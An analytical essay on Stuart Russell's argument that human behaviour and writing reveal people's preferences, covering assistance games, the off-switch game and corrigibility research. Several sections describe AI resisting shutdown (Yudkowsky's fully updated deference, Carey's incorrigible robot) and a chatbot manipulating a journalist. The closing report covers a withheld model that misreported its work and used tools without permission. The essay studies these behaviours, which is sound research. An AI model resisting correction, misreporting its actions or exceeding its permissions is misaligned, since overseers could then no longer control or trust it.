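# Stuart Russell's claim that the human record can teach machines what people want

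## What Russell claimed in "Human Compatible"

*Human Compatible* (2019), by Stuart Russell, is about how people could keep control of machines that make better decisions than they do. Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-founded its Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence and wrote the field's standard textbook with Peter Norvig. He proposes building machines that start out not knowing what people want and have to find out. He thinks they would have plenty of evidence to learn from, because people reveal what they want in what they choose, in what they write and film, and in how they arrange the places they live in. This abundance of evidence is one of his two reasons for optimism about the project.

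The argument takes up less than two pages (pp. 180–181), but it depends on a lot of earlier material in the book, starting with Russell's account of what is wrong with the usual way of building AI.

### The standard model

Russell calls the usual way of building AI the standard model, in which people supply a fixed objective and the machine optimizes it (pp. 10, 172). *If We Succeed* (2022) describes several forms the objective can take. A route-finder gets a goal and a cost for each step. A system that learns by trial and error gets a reward function, which scores how good each outcome is.

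People are bad at writing down everything they care about. In *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, a 2020 conversation with the physicist and podcaster Sean Carroll, Russell gave the example of a very capable machine told only to return carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level. The gas comes from human economic activity, so the machine could achieve its objective by getting rid of humans. If a rule prohibited killing, it could get the same result more slowly through a decades-long campaign to persuade people that having children is immoral. The standard model needs people to specify objectives perfectly, which Russell calls an engineering mistake. This mistake hardly mattered while machines were weak, because someone could switch the machine off, correct the objective and try again.

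### Three principles, and what "preference" means

Russell would replace the standard model with three principles (p. 173). A machine's only objective should be to realize human preferences as fully as it can. It should start out uncertain about what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour. He means these principles as a guide for researchers, not as laws for the machine to follow.

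Russell wants the machine to be uncertain about its objective so that it will defer to people, which means being ready to ask, wait, accept correction and let people switch it off. A machine that is sure of its objective has nothing to learn from a person shouting at it to stop, but an unsure machine can treat the shouting as information, since the person presumably objects to something and the machine's only job is to avoid what people object to (pp. 175–176). Russell works this out mathematically in what he calls assistance games, in which a machine must satisfy a person's preferences without knowing them at the start.

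Russell uses "preference" as a very broad technical term. If you watched two films, each showing a life you might lead in enough detail to amount to living it, your preference would be the one you would pick, unless you were indifferent (p. 173). The term covers everything from pizza toppings to entire lives, arbitrarily far into the future. It also covers how an outcome comes about. Someone may prefer failing alone to succeeding with a machine's help, in which case the machine should normally hold back (p. 314). In *If We Succeed*, Russell adds risk to the definition, so that people also rank gambles over complete futures. He admits in *Human Compatible* that this is an idealization. For instance, nobody is born with the preferences they hold as an adult, a problem he leaves to a later chapter (p. 174).

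Russell's third principle, about behaviour, gives the word "preference" a definite meaning (pp. 176–177). A machine cannot observe people's preferences directly, so something else has to connect it to them, and Russell uses people's choices. He assumes only that choices are related to preferences in some way, possibly a very complicated one. He thinks it is probably meaningless to say that a preference exists if it would not affect any choice the person makes or hypothetically might make.

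The word "hypothetically" extends the definition to choices that nobody has ever faced. This matters for the claim about data because no archive, however large, contains those choices. The closest evidence is what people have said or written about choices they imagined.

The principle also has a practical purpose, since a machine that knew nothing about human preferences would be useless, and it becomes more useful as it learns. If someone chooses sausage pizza over pineapple, the machine can easily infer which they prefer. Russell immediately adds that inference is harder when people choose between future lives, or when they choose in order to influence the machine. The worst complications come from people's imperfect rationality, which can keep their choices from reflecting what they want (p. 177).

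### The two reasons for optimism

People often ask Russell why he thinks his approach is at all feasible, given the momentum behind the standard model (p. 179). His first answer is economic. Machines that ask and defer can do far more for their owners than machines with fixed objectives, so people will want to buy them, and mistakes will be expensive. In his example, a household robot is minding hungry children and the refrigerator is empty. It cooks the family's cat because it knows the cat's nutritional value but not its sentimental value, and within hours the domestic-robot industry is out of business (p. 180). Since one careless firm could ruin all the others, Russell expects firms to band together and enforce safety standards.

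The cat example is also useful for the data argument, though Russell does not connect the two. A few novels or films would be enough for a machine to learn that families love their pets.

His second reason is that examples of human behaviour, the raw data for learning about preferences, are "so abundant" (p. 180). Some would come from direct observation. He says billions of machines with cameras, keyboards and touch screens could share what they record about billions of people, subject to privacy constraints. Other examples come from books, films and broadcasts, nearly all of which are about "people doing things (and other people being upset about it)" (p. 181). Even the dullest Sumerian and Egyptian records, of copper ingots traded for sacks of barley, give some insight into how people ranked one commodity against another.

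Much of the argument depends on the words in parentheses. A log of actions shows only what people did, while the human record, in the broad sense, is everything people have left behind that shows what they did and how others reacted. If a newspaper reports that a factory has poisoned a river, the residents' fury described in the article is much better evidence that people like clean water than the factory's conduct is.

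The last kind of data is the physical world, which people have arranged the way it is because, "very roughly", they like it that way (p. 181). Russell imagines an alien who visits Earth while all the humans are away on holiday and looks into their houses. Carpets lie on the floors because people like soft, warm surfaces and dislike loud footsteps. Vases stand in the middle of tables because people don't want them to fall and break. Anything that nature did not arrange is a clue to what people want, and a note in the book cites research on inferring preferences from the state of a room (p. 315). The qualifier "very roughly" is needed because much of the world is the way it is only because the alternative cost too much, or because it suited whoever owned the land.

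Russell gives his main qualifications on the same page. The written and broadcast material includes propaganda, fiction, the ravings of lunatics and the pronouncements of politicians, and even its honest authors may be deluded. He answers that a machine need not take any of it at face value. It should treat a statement as a move in a game, made by someone with reasons for making it, rather than as a report of fact. On this reading, a minister's speech praising a new dam is evidence that the minister wanted the audience to approve of the dam, but not necessarily that the minister approves of it.

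This seems right, but it makes the job harder. To interpret a move, you need some idea of what the player is after, and that is part of what the machine is supposed to learn. Russell knows about this kind of circularity, and the assistance games later in the book resolve it in simple cases with one person and one robot (pp. 194–196). Nothing on these pages resolves it for a library. He has shown that what he calls "raw data" is abundant, but how much a machine can learn about preferences from it is a further question.

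The next section, "Reasons for Caution" (pp. 181–183), is about competition. The first company to sell a fully self-driving car stands to gain an enormous advantage, so companies have a reason to cut corners on safety. Countries racing each other to advanced AI face the same temptation. These points count against the economic argument but not the data argument. Russell leaves the difficulties with people themselves for a later chapter, "Complications: Us".

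### Earlier and later versions

Russell used to put his doubts about people closer to the claim. In "Will They Make Us Better People?", a 2015 essay for the website Edge, he first concedes that humans are inconsistent, irrational and weak-willed, that their values vary by region, and that small errors in a machine's picture of those values might do more damage as the machine gets more capable. He then gives his reasons for optimism, starting with the plentiful data about human actions and, "crucially, about our attitudes to those actions". He compares this to customary international law, which lawyers derive from what states habitually do when they act out of a sense of obligation. The comparison is a good one because habit alone does not make law, just as actions alone, in Russell's view, do not settle what people want.

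Slides for a January 2017 conference talk by Russell (2017) follow the same structure. They list "vast amounts of evidence" first among the reasons for optimism and economic incentives second, and the reasons for pessimism begin with humans being nasty, irrational and inconsistent. Three months later, Russell presented the argument to a general audience in the TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI* (2017). He said that machines are going to read everything the human race has written, and that most of it is about human beings doing things, so there is a huge amount of data to learn from. He then turned to the economic incentive and the example of the unlucky cat. He also granted, when discussing how a machine should interpret its evidence, that books are very biased.

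In "Human Compatible" (2019), Russell puts economics first and moves most of his worry about people to another chapter. Someone who reads only "Reasons for Optimism" will therefore find him more optimistic than his audiences did in 2015 and 2017. His 2022 essay is more cautious again. It adds inaction, commands, requests, permissions, artifacts and social structures to the list of evidence, but puts little emphasis on how much evidence there is and spends several paragraphs on why it is hard to interpret.

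### What Russell did not claim

Russell did not claim that the inference would be easy, or that a machine could ever finish it. He told Carroll that development economists and moral philosophers have written whole books about what people need, but none of them covers what colour people would like the sky to be, because nobody has ever changed it to find out. More data of the same kind would not fill that gap. Russell thinks it pretty unlikely that machines will ever have enough information to predict people's preferences fully, particularly about things no one has experienced. His design can still work, at least in principle, because a machine that is uncertain about people's preferences has a reason to ask.

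Russell wants machines to learn what people want without copying their behavior or adopting their desires. He points out that criminologists study crime without becoming criminals. Similarly, a machine that watches an official take bribes to pay for his children's education should learn what the official wants for his children, not how to take bribes (p. 179). A robot that observes Russell's mornings should learn that he sometimes wants coffee, but should not come to want coffee itself (pp. 192–193). He allows that people who actively prefer the suffering of others may need different treatment.

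Russell says the most common misunderstanding is that he wants to install one ideal set of values in every machine (p. 177). The book's notes trace a version of it to a 2016 Slate article by Adam Elkus. In a passage that Currier reproduces on a blog about information ethics, Elkus asked why researchers like Russell, whom the article describes as "Western, well-off, white male cisgender", should get to decide which human values go into a machine. Russell replies that putting in values is the mistake he warns against, because nobody can get them right. He wants machines to predict which life each person would prefer, using a separate model for each of billions of people. He notes that Facebook already kept more than two billion individual profiles (p. 178). In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he writes that technology should respond to human values and needs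 "whatever they are", since people may not be able to articulate them.

Years later, the editor of Noema magazine wrote that humanity has no single conception of the good life for AI to follow. Russell answered that nobody he knew in the field thought otherwise, as Gardels reports in *Human-Compatible AI*. Russell argued that a machine that simply added up everyone's preferences would automatically respect their differences. If an action affected only people in China, the machine would follow their preferences, and likewise for Americans. If an action affects both groups and they disagree, some preferences must go unmet, and he says that would be true whether an AI system, the United Nations or God made the decision.

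That deals with the charge that Russell wants to pick the values. Elkus also asked who should have the social, political and economic power to make AI obey them. He considered this the harder problem and doubted that any amount of data-driven algorithms would solve it. In the book, Russell starts by counting everyone equally (p. 174). But a company or government that owns the machine could know exactly what everyone wants and still give some people more weight, and further evidence about preferences would not stop it.

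## How a machine could learn from one person's choices

Russell works out the mathematics of his proposal for the simplest case, with one robot, Robbie, and one person, Harriet. Robbie only has to find out what Harriet wants, because there are no other people's preferences to weigh against hers.

### Inferring a preference from a choice

The basic tool is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. In the Bayesian version, Robbie starts with a prior, the probabilities it gives to Harriet's possible preferences before it sees a piece of evidence. It then raises the probability of the preferences that would make her behaviour likely and lowers the others.

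In Russell's example (p. 192), an airline offers Harriet a window seat and she accepts it without checking whether an aisle seat is free. Maybe she likes windows, or maybe she prefers the aisle and wasn't paying attention. To use illustrative numbers, suppose Robbie starts with a 50% probability that Harriet wants an aisle seat. It assigns a 20% probability to her accepting a window seat unchecked if she wants the aisle, and 80% if she doesn't. The probability that she wants the aisle and accepts the window is then 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and the probability that she doesn't and accepts is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Since she accepted, Robbie divides 0.1 by the total of 0.5 and gets a 20% probability that she wants the aisle. If she does the same on her next trip, that falls to about 6%.

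Russell said in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, that people infer what others want from their actions all the time without noticing. If you see someone take money from a cash machine, you assume they wanted cash. If they step back and do it again, you start to doubt that, and when you spot someone filming them, you conclude that they are acting in a movie.

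He also said that machines could use books and other parts of the human record to build a "general prior about human preferences" and then refine it for each person they deal with. A machine might learn that someone is a vegan, then that they voted for President Trump, and gradually build a more specific model of that individual.

In the airline seat example, suppose booking records suggest that 70% of travellers want an aisle seat. Robbie then starts with a 70% prior that Harriet wants one, instead of 50%. After she accepts one window seat, its estimate falls to 37%, compared with 20% if it had started at 50%. After two, the estimates are 13% and 6%. The prior matters less with every choice Robbie sees, so for things Harriet does often, the record mostly helps Robbie learn her preferences sooner. For things she will do once or never, Robbie has little besides the prior, and it can't test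 a harmful action, such as cooking her cat, to find out whether she objects.

### Why watching is not enough

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, points out that IRL assumes the person acts as if no robot were there. But making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make coffee. If Harriet knows that Robbie is watching and will have to make the coffee tomorrow, she will show it where the spare coffee is and explain what to do if the pot has sat on the hotplate too long. Robbie might ask what the button with the steam symbol does. A robot that assumed Harriet was just making coffee as quickly as she could might mistake the steps she added for teaching, such as opening cupboards, for things she enjoys.

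The alternative is the assistance game, also called cooperative IRL. Its two players, Harriet and Robbie, share one reward function. Harriet knows the parameter θ, which encodes her preferences. Robbie doesn't, though both know the prior over its possible values. At each step, both players see the state of the world and each other's actions, and both receive the reward R(s, a<sub>H</sub>, a<sub>R</sub>; θ), which depends on the state, both actions and θ. The best pair of strategies has the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for a little less. No rule requires Harriet to teach or Robbie to learn, but they do so because it raises their shared reward.

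Russell illustrates this with a game about office supplies (pp. 194–196). A paperclip is worth θ dollars to Harriet and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Robbie starts by treating every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Harriet first makes two items. Robbie sees what she made, then makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

If Harriet were alone, she would have no reason to make one of each unless she valued paperclips and staples equally. With Robbie watching, she makes two staples if a paperclip is worth less than 44.6 cents to her, one of each if it is worth between 44.6 and 55.4 cents, and two paperclips if it is worth more. Robbie infers from her choice which range the value falls in, then makes 90 staples, 50 of each or 90 paperclips.

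At the lower cut-off, Harriet does equally well by making two staples or one of each item. Two staples followed by Robbie's 90 are worth 92(1 − θ) dollars to her. One of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51 dollars whatever θ is. These are equal when θ = 41/92, or about 44.6 cents. If a paperclip is worth 49 cents to her, making one of each loses her 2 cents on her own two items but gains her $4.10 on Robbie's. This works only if both players attach the same meaning to each choice. A Harriet who hadn't done the algebra might make two staples at 49 cents, and Robbie would wrongly infer that she valued a paperclip at less than 44.6 cents.

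Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared teaching with ordinary expert behaviour in a simulated navigation task. The expert went straight to the best spot on the map and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was and little else. The teacher visited both good areas, which gave the robot a much better idea of what was valuable.

A robot that never expects people to teach it can also become impossible to correct. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, analyse a toy task in which a person and a robot build a shape from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person and then the robot each add one more. The person wants either a tall shape, with one new block on top and one at the side, or a squat shape, with both at the side.

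Suppose she wants the squat shape, but the robot starts with an 80% probability that she wants the tall one. She puts her block at the side. Someone building the tall shape alone could have started with either block, so the robot treats her move as weak evidence that she wants the squat one. Its probability for the squat shape rises from 20% to 33%, which is still below half, so it puts the last block on top. Putting her block on top would not have helped her either. Whenever this robot starts with a probability above two-thirds for the wrong shape, she has no move that gets her the right one.

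A robot that expects the person to be teaching it would reason that someone who wanted the tall shape would have started at the top to make this clear, so a block at the side must mean the squat shape. In this task, the robot is always right if the person reliably picks the clearer move. This matters when the robot's prior comes from the human record. If nine people in ten build the tall shape, a well-informed robot will start out 90% sure of it, and the tenth person needs a way to correct the robot.

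### The off-switch game

Russell also uses assistance games to explain why an unsure machine would let people switch it off. In his simple version of a model from *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Robbie is deciding whether to book Harriet an expensive hotel (pp. 196–199). It can book the room, switch itself off, or propose the booking and wait for Harriet to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

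Robbie thinks the hotel's value to Harriet could be anything from −40 to +60, with every value equally likely. Booking now is therefore worth +10 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If Robbie waits, there is a 40% chance that the hotel is bad for Harriet, in which case she switches Robbie off and gets 0. There is a 60% chance that it is good for her, in which case she lets Robbie book it and gets +30 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 30 = +18.

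The extra 8 is the value of Harriet's veto, which spares her an average loss of 20 in 40% of cases. If asking is free and she objects only when objecting makes her better off, waiting is never worth less than acting. *The Off-Switch Game* compares this result to a standard theorem that free information never has negative expected value.

Now suppose Robbie has learned more about Harriet and is sure that the hotel is worth between +20 and +40 to her. Booking is worth +30 on average, and so is asking first, because she would say yes in every case. If asking inconveniences Harriet at all, even by taking a few seconds of her time, Robbie does better to book without asking.

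Robbie can stop deferring to Harriet while it still has real doubts. If it thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and +60 to her, there is a one-in-seven chance that she would say no, but waiting for her answer is worth only about 0.7 more than acting. If an interruption is worth −1 to her, Robbie won't ask.

This is sensible for an assistant, since people don't want to approve every purchase. But it complicates Russell's optimism, because the abundant evidence that would help machines learn what people want would also remove the uncertainty that makes them defer. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) find that this uncertainty is necessary for a machine to leave its off switch alone, even when they model the person as an imperfect reasoner.

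The tension is milder with some kinds of evidence than others. From novels, Robbie would mostly learn the answers to questions it should never have to ask, such as whether to cook the cat, and it would still be unsure about Harriet's taste in hotels. But Russell also expects machines to watch people directly, and a machine that saw all of Harriet's bookings and messages might eventually have very few questions left to ask her.

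### When the machine has nothing left to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that because of this problem, assistance games would not let people keep control of a very capable machine. His objection is called "fully updated deference". The Astral Codex Ten blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it and reports a short exchange between him and Russell.

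Yudkowsky argues that Robbie has an option missing from the hotel example. It could refuse to be switched off, keep studying people until it had learned everything useful, and then act on its final estimate of what they want. If Robbie is much better than people at getting things done, it will expect this to go better than letting them switch it off and carry on without it. Robbie could act while still uncertain, once more evidence would not be worth the time and effort of gathering it. Since it can foresee reaching that point, it has a reason to resist being switched off today.

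This is a problem if the final estimate is wrong. The post describes a hypothetical machine that has concluded that people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour. The machine is uncertain about the colour and will take careful account of anything people say about it, but it will ignore what they say about the paperclips.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky option worth either +2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, a sign error in the robot's code leads it to believe that the risky option is worth either +2 or +54. The faulty robot is still uncertain, but it prefers both possibilities to the safe option, so it takes the risky option whatever the human says. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the robot sees nothing to gain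 by obeying. The human therefore receives −50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5, which outweighs the most the human could gain in all the other cases.

Carey found that hard-coding the robot to obey a shutdown command makes the game worth playing again, but only if the robot cannot avoid situations where the command works. Carey would like shutdown to depend on something like one small, verified piece of code, because otherwise the robot's entire model of human preferences has to be correct.

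Russell argues in the book (pp. 200–202) that it is dangerous for Robbie to become certain only if its prior excludes Harriet's true preferences. If the prior includes them, enough evidence will lead Robbie to them, assuming her choices can distinguish them from the alternatives, which is a separate problem. A robot that knows what Harriet wants has no reason to do anything she would want to stop.

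Suppose Robbie assumes that a paperclip is worth between 25 and 75 cents to Harriet, when its real value to her is 12 cents. She keeps turning down trades that would be worthwhile at 25 cents. Robbie has ruled out 12 cents, so it has to treat her refusals as mistakes, and it settles on 25 cents because that value requires the fewest. More evidence makes Robbie more confident in this wrong value. It would still have some doubt after a handful of choices, but practically none after ten thousand.

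Russell's remedy is to build machines that never completely rule out any preference, but in 2019 he knew of no working example. Carey had already argued that nobody can feasibly compute with every possible world and every possible set of values. Real systems will need shortcuts, and any shortcut might exclude something important.

In the 2022 exchange, Russell again replied that a machine could become certain of something terrible only if its prior had ruled out everything better. He added that if a machine pursues slightly wrong preferences and people still get 99.9% of the value they could have had, they are probably much better off than they would be on their own. This is true, but it assumes the errors will have small effects, which Yudkowsky disputes. He expects any learning rule people currently know how to state to settle on an estimate so far from real human values that maximizing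 it would destroy everything people care about. He also thinks the machine would not let anyone edit the rule afterwards.

Yudkowsky and Russell did not reach agreement. Yudkowsky seems right that a machine's uncertainty doesn't give people a permanent off switch, because the switch works only while the machine thinks they have something to teach it. But Russell also seems right that losing the switch is a disaster only if the machine has learned the wrong thing. Much therefore depends on the machine's prior, which the human record is supposed to improve. The record should help prevent gross errors, since hardly any novel would make sense if people wanted a universe full of paperclips. It is less clear that it would help with preferences nobody has thought to write down.

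### How far assistance games have got

For years, researchers could solve only very small assistance games, because the computation grows quickly with the number of possible preferences. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the complexity by an exponential factor, but the problems stayed small. According to *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), earlier work had considered fewer than 20 possible goals. The game in that paper, which Russell helped develop, has more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals.

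The experiment takes place in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. Only the person can see the plan of the house, so the assistant has to work out what to build from what the person does. Each correct action earns a point and each incorrect one loses a point. A standard trial-and-error method failed because most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and lost points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero instead trains a neural network to predict both the finished house and the person's next actions, then uses those predictions to plan ahead.

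The researchers took the houses from an existing dataset. They based their model of the human player on a planning algorithm and just 18 recorded sessions with five people. With this simulated player, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the player's own actions from 245 to 179. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with its help. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. If someone broke a block off a wall that the assistant had built too high, the assistant could work out the right height and remove the other extra blocks.

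This is impressive progress on the computation, but it does not address the 12-cent problem. The test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same collection as the training houses, so the results give little evidence of how it would treat someone who wanted something quite different.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies assistance games to language models, AI systems trained first to predict human text. Its method, REVOIR, has a language model write several guesses about what the user wants and weight them by how well they fit the conversation. The model then simulates the user's answers to a possible question and estimates how much better it could do after hearing them. It asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking, which is much the same calculation as Robbie's with the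 hotel.

In one test, the assistant had to prepare meals in a simulated kitchen for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. For new users, REVOIR satisfied 49.5% of preferences with no examples and 56% when it could draw on other users' preferences. The difference roughly indicates how much a general prior helps in a small domain. A rival model trained specifically for the task satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions.

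In a separate question-answering test, REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could easily correct its answers afterwards, as the theory predicts. Ordinary reasoning models did not make this trade-off between asking first and being corrected later, and they generally asked fewer clarifying questions when Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let them reason for longer.

REVOIR also comes a little closer to Russell's remedy, because its language model can add new guesses to the list of possible preferences as the conversation goes on. If Harriet wants something unusual, Robbie could start considering it after she objects, but only if the language model generates that guess.

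## What machines have learned from human writing and surroundings

Robbie could watch Harriet make choices, but much of the evidence Russell counts on is less direct. It consists of the rooms people have arranged and the things they have written.

### Inferring preferences from a room

AIhub's *learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives the example of walking into a room and finding an elaborate house of cards. You would be careful not to knock it down, although you have probably never seen one before and your hunter-gatherer ancestors certainly hadn't. You can tell that someone worked hard to build it, which they wouldn't have done unless they cared about it.

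Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). In their main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. The robot has never seen Alice do anything, only the room as she left it, with the vase intact.

For each reward function Alice might have, RLSP adds up the probabilities of all the histories of her actions that end with the room as the robot found it. It then picks the reward function that best explains the room, given its prior. It assumes that Alice usually does what is best for her but sometimes slips. The probability that she takes an action is proportional to e<sup>Q</sup>, where Q measures how well she can expect to do after taking it. She picks at random between two equally good actions,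 but if the Q of one is 3 units higher, she takes that one 95% of the time.

Suppose Alice has crossed the room five times, and someone who didn't care about the vase would break it on one crossing in four. If she doesn't care, the vase would survive all five crossings with probability 0.75<sup>5</sup>, or about 24%. If she does care, it would almost certainly survive. A robot that initially assigned a 50% probability to her caring should raise it to about 81% if it finds the vase intact, and to more than 99% if the vase is still intact after twenty crossings. But if the vase stands in a corner she never goes near, it would survive either way, so the robot learns nothing about whether she cares.

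Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in small simulated grid worlds. In the room with the vase, the robot using RLSP walked around it. In another room, a toy train ran around a track and would break if the robot stepped on it. The robot using RLSP avoided the train too. With a simpler method that penalized any change to the room, the robot broke the train immediately, because a broken train stops moving and so no longer changes the room.

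A robot using RLSP could also infer tasks that nobody had given it. When the robot found two apples in a basket near some apple trees, it went on picking apples. When it found a running train and one battery where there had been two, it gave the train the remaining battery. Two other methods, designed to avoid side effects, would not do this unless the stated objective rewarded keeping the train running.

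Some of RLSP's inferences were wrong. It inferred that Alice slightly liked standing on carpets, when she usually crossed them just to reach her door. Russell's visiting alien, who sees carpets and infers that people like soft floors, could make the same kind of mistake. In the battery test, RLSP could hardly determine whether Alice wanted to run the train or get rid of batteries. It gave some weight to both, which happened to lead to the right action.

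RLSP also failed a test in which the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken. The robot treated the vase as unimportant and walked straight through it. It did better when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then had to consider routes that would have taken her past the vase. It avoided the vase, and in the original room it also no longer inferred that she liked carpets.

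RLSP's results depended on how long it assumed Alice had been at work. If the assumed time was too short, it learned little. If the time was too long, it was still good at learning what to leave alone, since a vase that has survived longer is better evidence that someone is protecting it. But it became worse at learning what to do, because picking only two apples in a hundred steps suggests that Alice doesn't want apples very much.

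Shah and colleagues call their assumptions unrealistic. The robot knew exactly how its world worked, the researchers had listed by hand the features that might matter, and only one person had ever acted in that world. They also point out that some preferences would leave no trace in the surroundings. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, but they did not put it there, so RLSP would not infer that they want it.

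Two years later, Lindner, Shah and Abbeel (2021), in *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past*, removed some of these assumptions. Their version learns which features to track and how to simulate actions backwards in time. In a physics simulator, it could reproduce a particular skill from a single moment of an expert performance. It also passed several of the original grid-world tests, including those with the vase, the apples and the battery.

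This is good evidence that the inference Russell describes is possible, but weak evidence that it would work in an ordinary house, where several people have compromised over the furniture, the landlord chose the carpet and nobody has got round to fixing the shelf. A machine could also learn about the vase much more easily by reading some of what people have written about broken vases, without having to reconstruct Alice's movements.

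### Training on the written record

In *Russell's Human Compatible*, a 2020 review on his blog, the economist Robin Hanson called Russell's proposal a "huge and expensive change" to how people build AI. He said this would require machines to look at everything humans have ever done, infer all human preferences from it, keep the result up to date and use it for every automated decision. Hanson thought AI might instead consist of many small services, none with a very wide scope of action. He saw no case for such a change before anyone knew what the machines would look like.

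Companies have since paid for a large part of this work by training language models on much of the written record. Models that predict text well turned out to be useful enough that people would pay for them, so nobody had to persuade the companies to do it for the sake of safety. Russell's optimism about the cost of collecting and processing the data has held up much better than Hanson's scepticism.

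In Hanson's description, machines should also use what they learn about preferences to make all their decisions, but companies have not built machines that do this. After a language model has learned to predict text, companies usually train it further on people's ratings and on tasks with checkable results. Both methods are closer to the standard model than to an assistance game.

In *Book review*, a review of "Human Compatible" on the forum LessWrong, the reviewer did not see how anyone could give a machine an objective that depends on concepts like "human" or "preference" before it had learned a lot about the world. The reviewer asked whether the machine could start with an easier objective and switch later. The way language models are trained helps with this problem, because they start with an easier objective, predicting text, and learn the concepts along the way. It is still unknown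 whether anyone can then switch them to Russell's objective.

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues tested how well GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, could predict people's responses in 70 survey experiments run on representative samples of Americans. They gave it the study materials, asked how different groups of participants would respond, and used its answers to calculate the effect of each message or scenario. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. The correlation was no lower for experiments that researchers had not yet published, so the model could not simply have remembered the results.

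That study predicted averages rather than individual choices, which are what Russell wants to predict. Marcel Binz and colleagues came closer to predicting individuals in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Nature, 2025). They took Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, and trained it further on more than 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, all written out as text. The resulting model, Centaur, had to predict each choice from the experiment's instructions and the participant's earlier choices.

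Binz and colleagues kept some participants out of the training data. If the paper's scores are converted into probabilities, Centaur gave an average of roughly 64% to the choices these people made. The specialised models that psychologists had built for particular experiments gave about 57%, and Llama without the extra training gave about 56%. The Llama result is the most relevant to Russell's claim because a model trained mostly on ordinary text predicted choices in the laboratory almost as well as models that experts had designed for the purpose.

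Centaur also did well when the researchers replaced the spaceships in one task with magic carpets, when they gave people three options instead of two, and when they tested it on logical reasoning, which was not in the training data.

Critics doubt that the system models human thinking. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test where people manage about seven. A model can therefore predict people well in familiar tasks without sharing their limits.

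In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions in some tasks with an order to always give the same answer. Centaur often still predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions. This suggests that it relies partly on patterns in the sequences of choices, so it might do worse in a truly new situation.

### Knowing that someone wants coffee

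Russell's robot is supposed to learn that he wants coffee without starting to want it too. The first stage of a language model's training blurs this distinction, because to predict what a person who wants coffee will write next, the model has to produce the request for coffee.

In *How Not to Destroy the World With AI*, a 2023 lecture at Berkeley, Russell warned that because people write in pursuit of goals, such as persuading someone or winning an election, a system trained to imitate their writing may acquire similar goals and pursue them itself. One of his examples was the Bing chatbot that tried to convince the journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife. The chatbot may only have been continuing a familiar kind of story rather than pursuing a goal, but the difference hardly matters to Roose.

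So the training that gives machines so much knowledge of human preferences is also a kind of imitation, which Russell's design was supposed to avoid. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that this knowledge is good news anyway. He said that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used to think a major difficulty was writing down a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a person can. GPT-4 could more or less tell them apart, and anyone could query it. Barnett concluded that this part of the problem had turned out to be easier than MIRI expected, though he did not claim that GPT-4 was motivated to act on its judgments.

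Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misread the old argument. He had always expected a highly capable AI to understand what people value, and thought the hard part was getting it to care. He thinks it is much harder to put something into a machine's preferences than into its predictions. Rob Bensinger, also at MIRI, had made the same point in his 2013 essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care*.

Barnett's point supports Russell's data argument, since Russell hoped the human record would provide a model of human preferences that people can query. Yudkowsky argues that the data still doesn't support Russell's first principle, that the machine's only objective should be to realize those preferences.

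*Book review* considers the risk of using a machine's predictions about people's preferences as its objective. A naive machine might predict that King Midas will be happier if everything he touches turns to gold. If that prediction becomes its objective, the machine has a reason to resist learning that he regrets the change. Russell proposes keeping the machine uncertain about what people want, but ordinary training on ratings is not designed to do that.

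### The model OpenAI held back

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports the reasons that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, gave the Wall Street Journal. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It was also more likely to proceed without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

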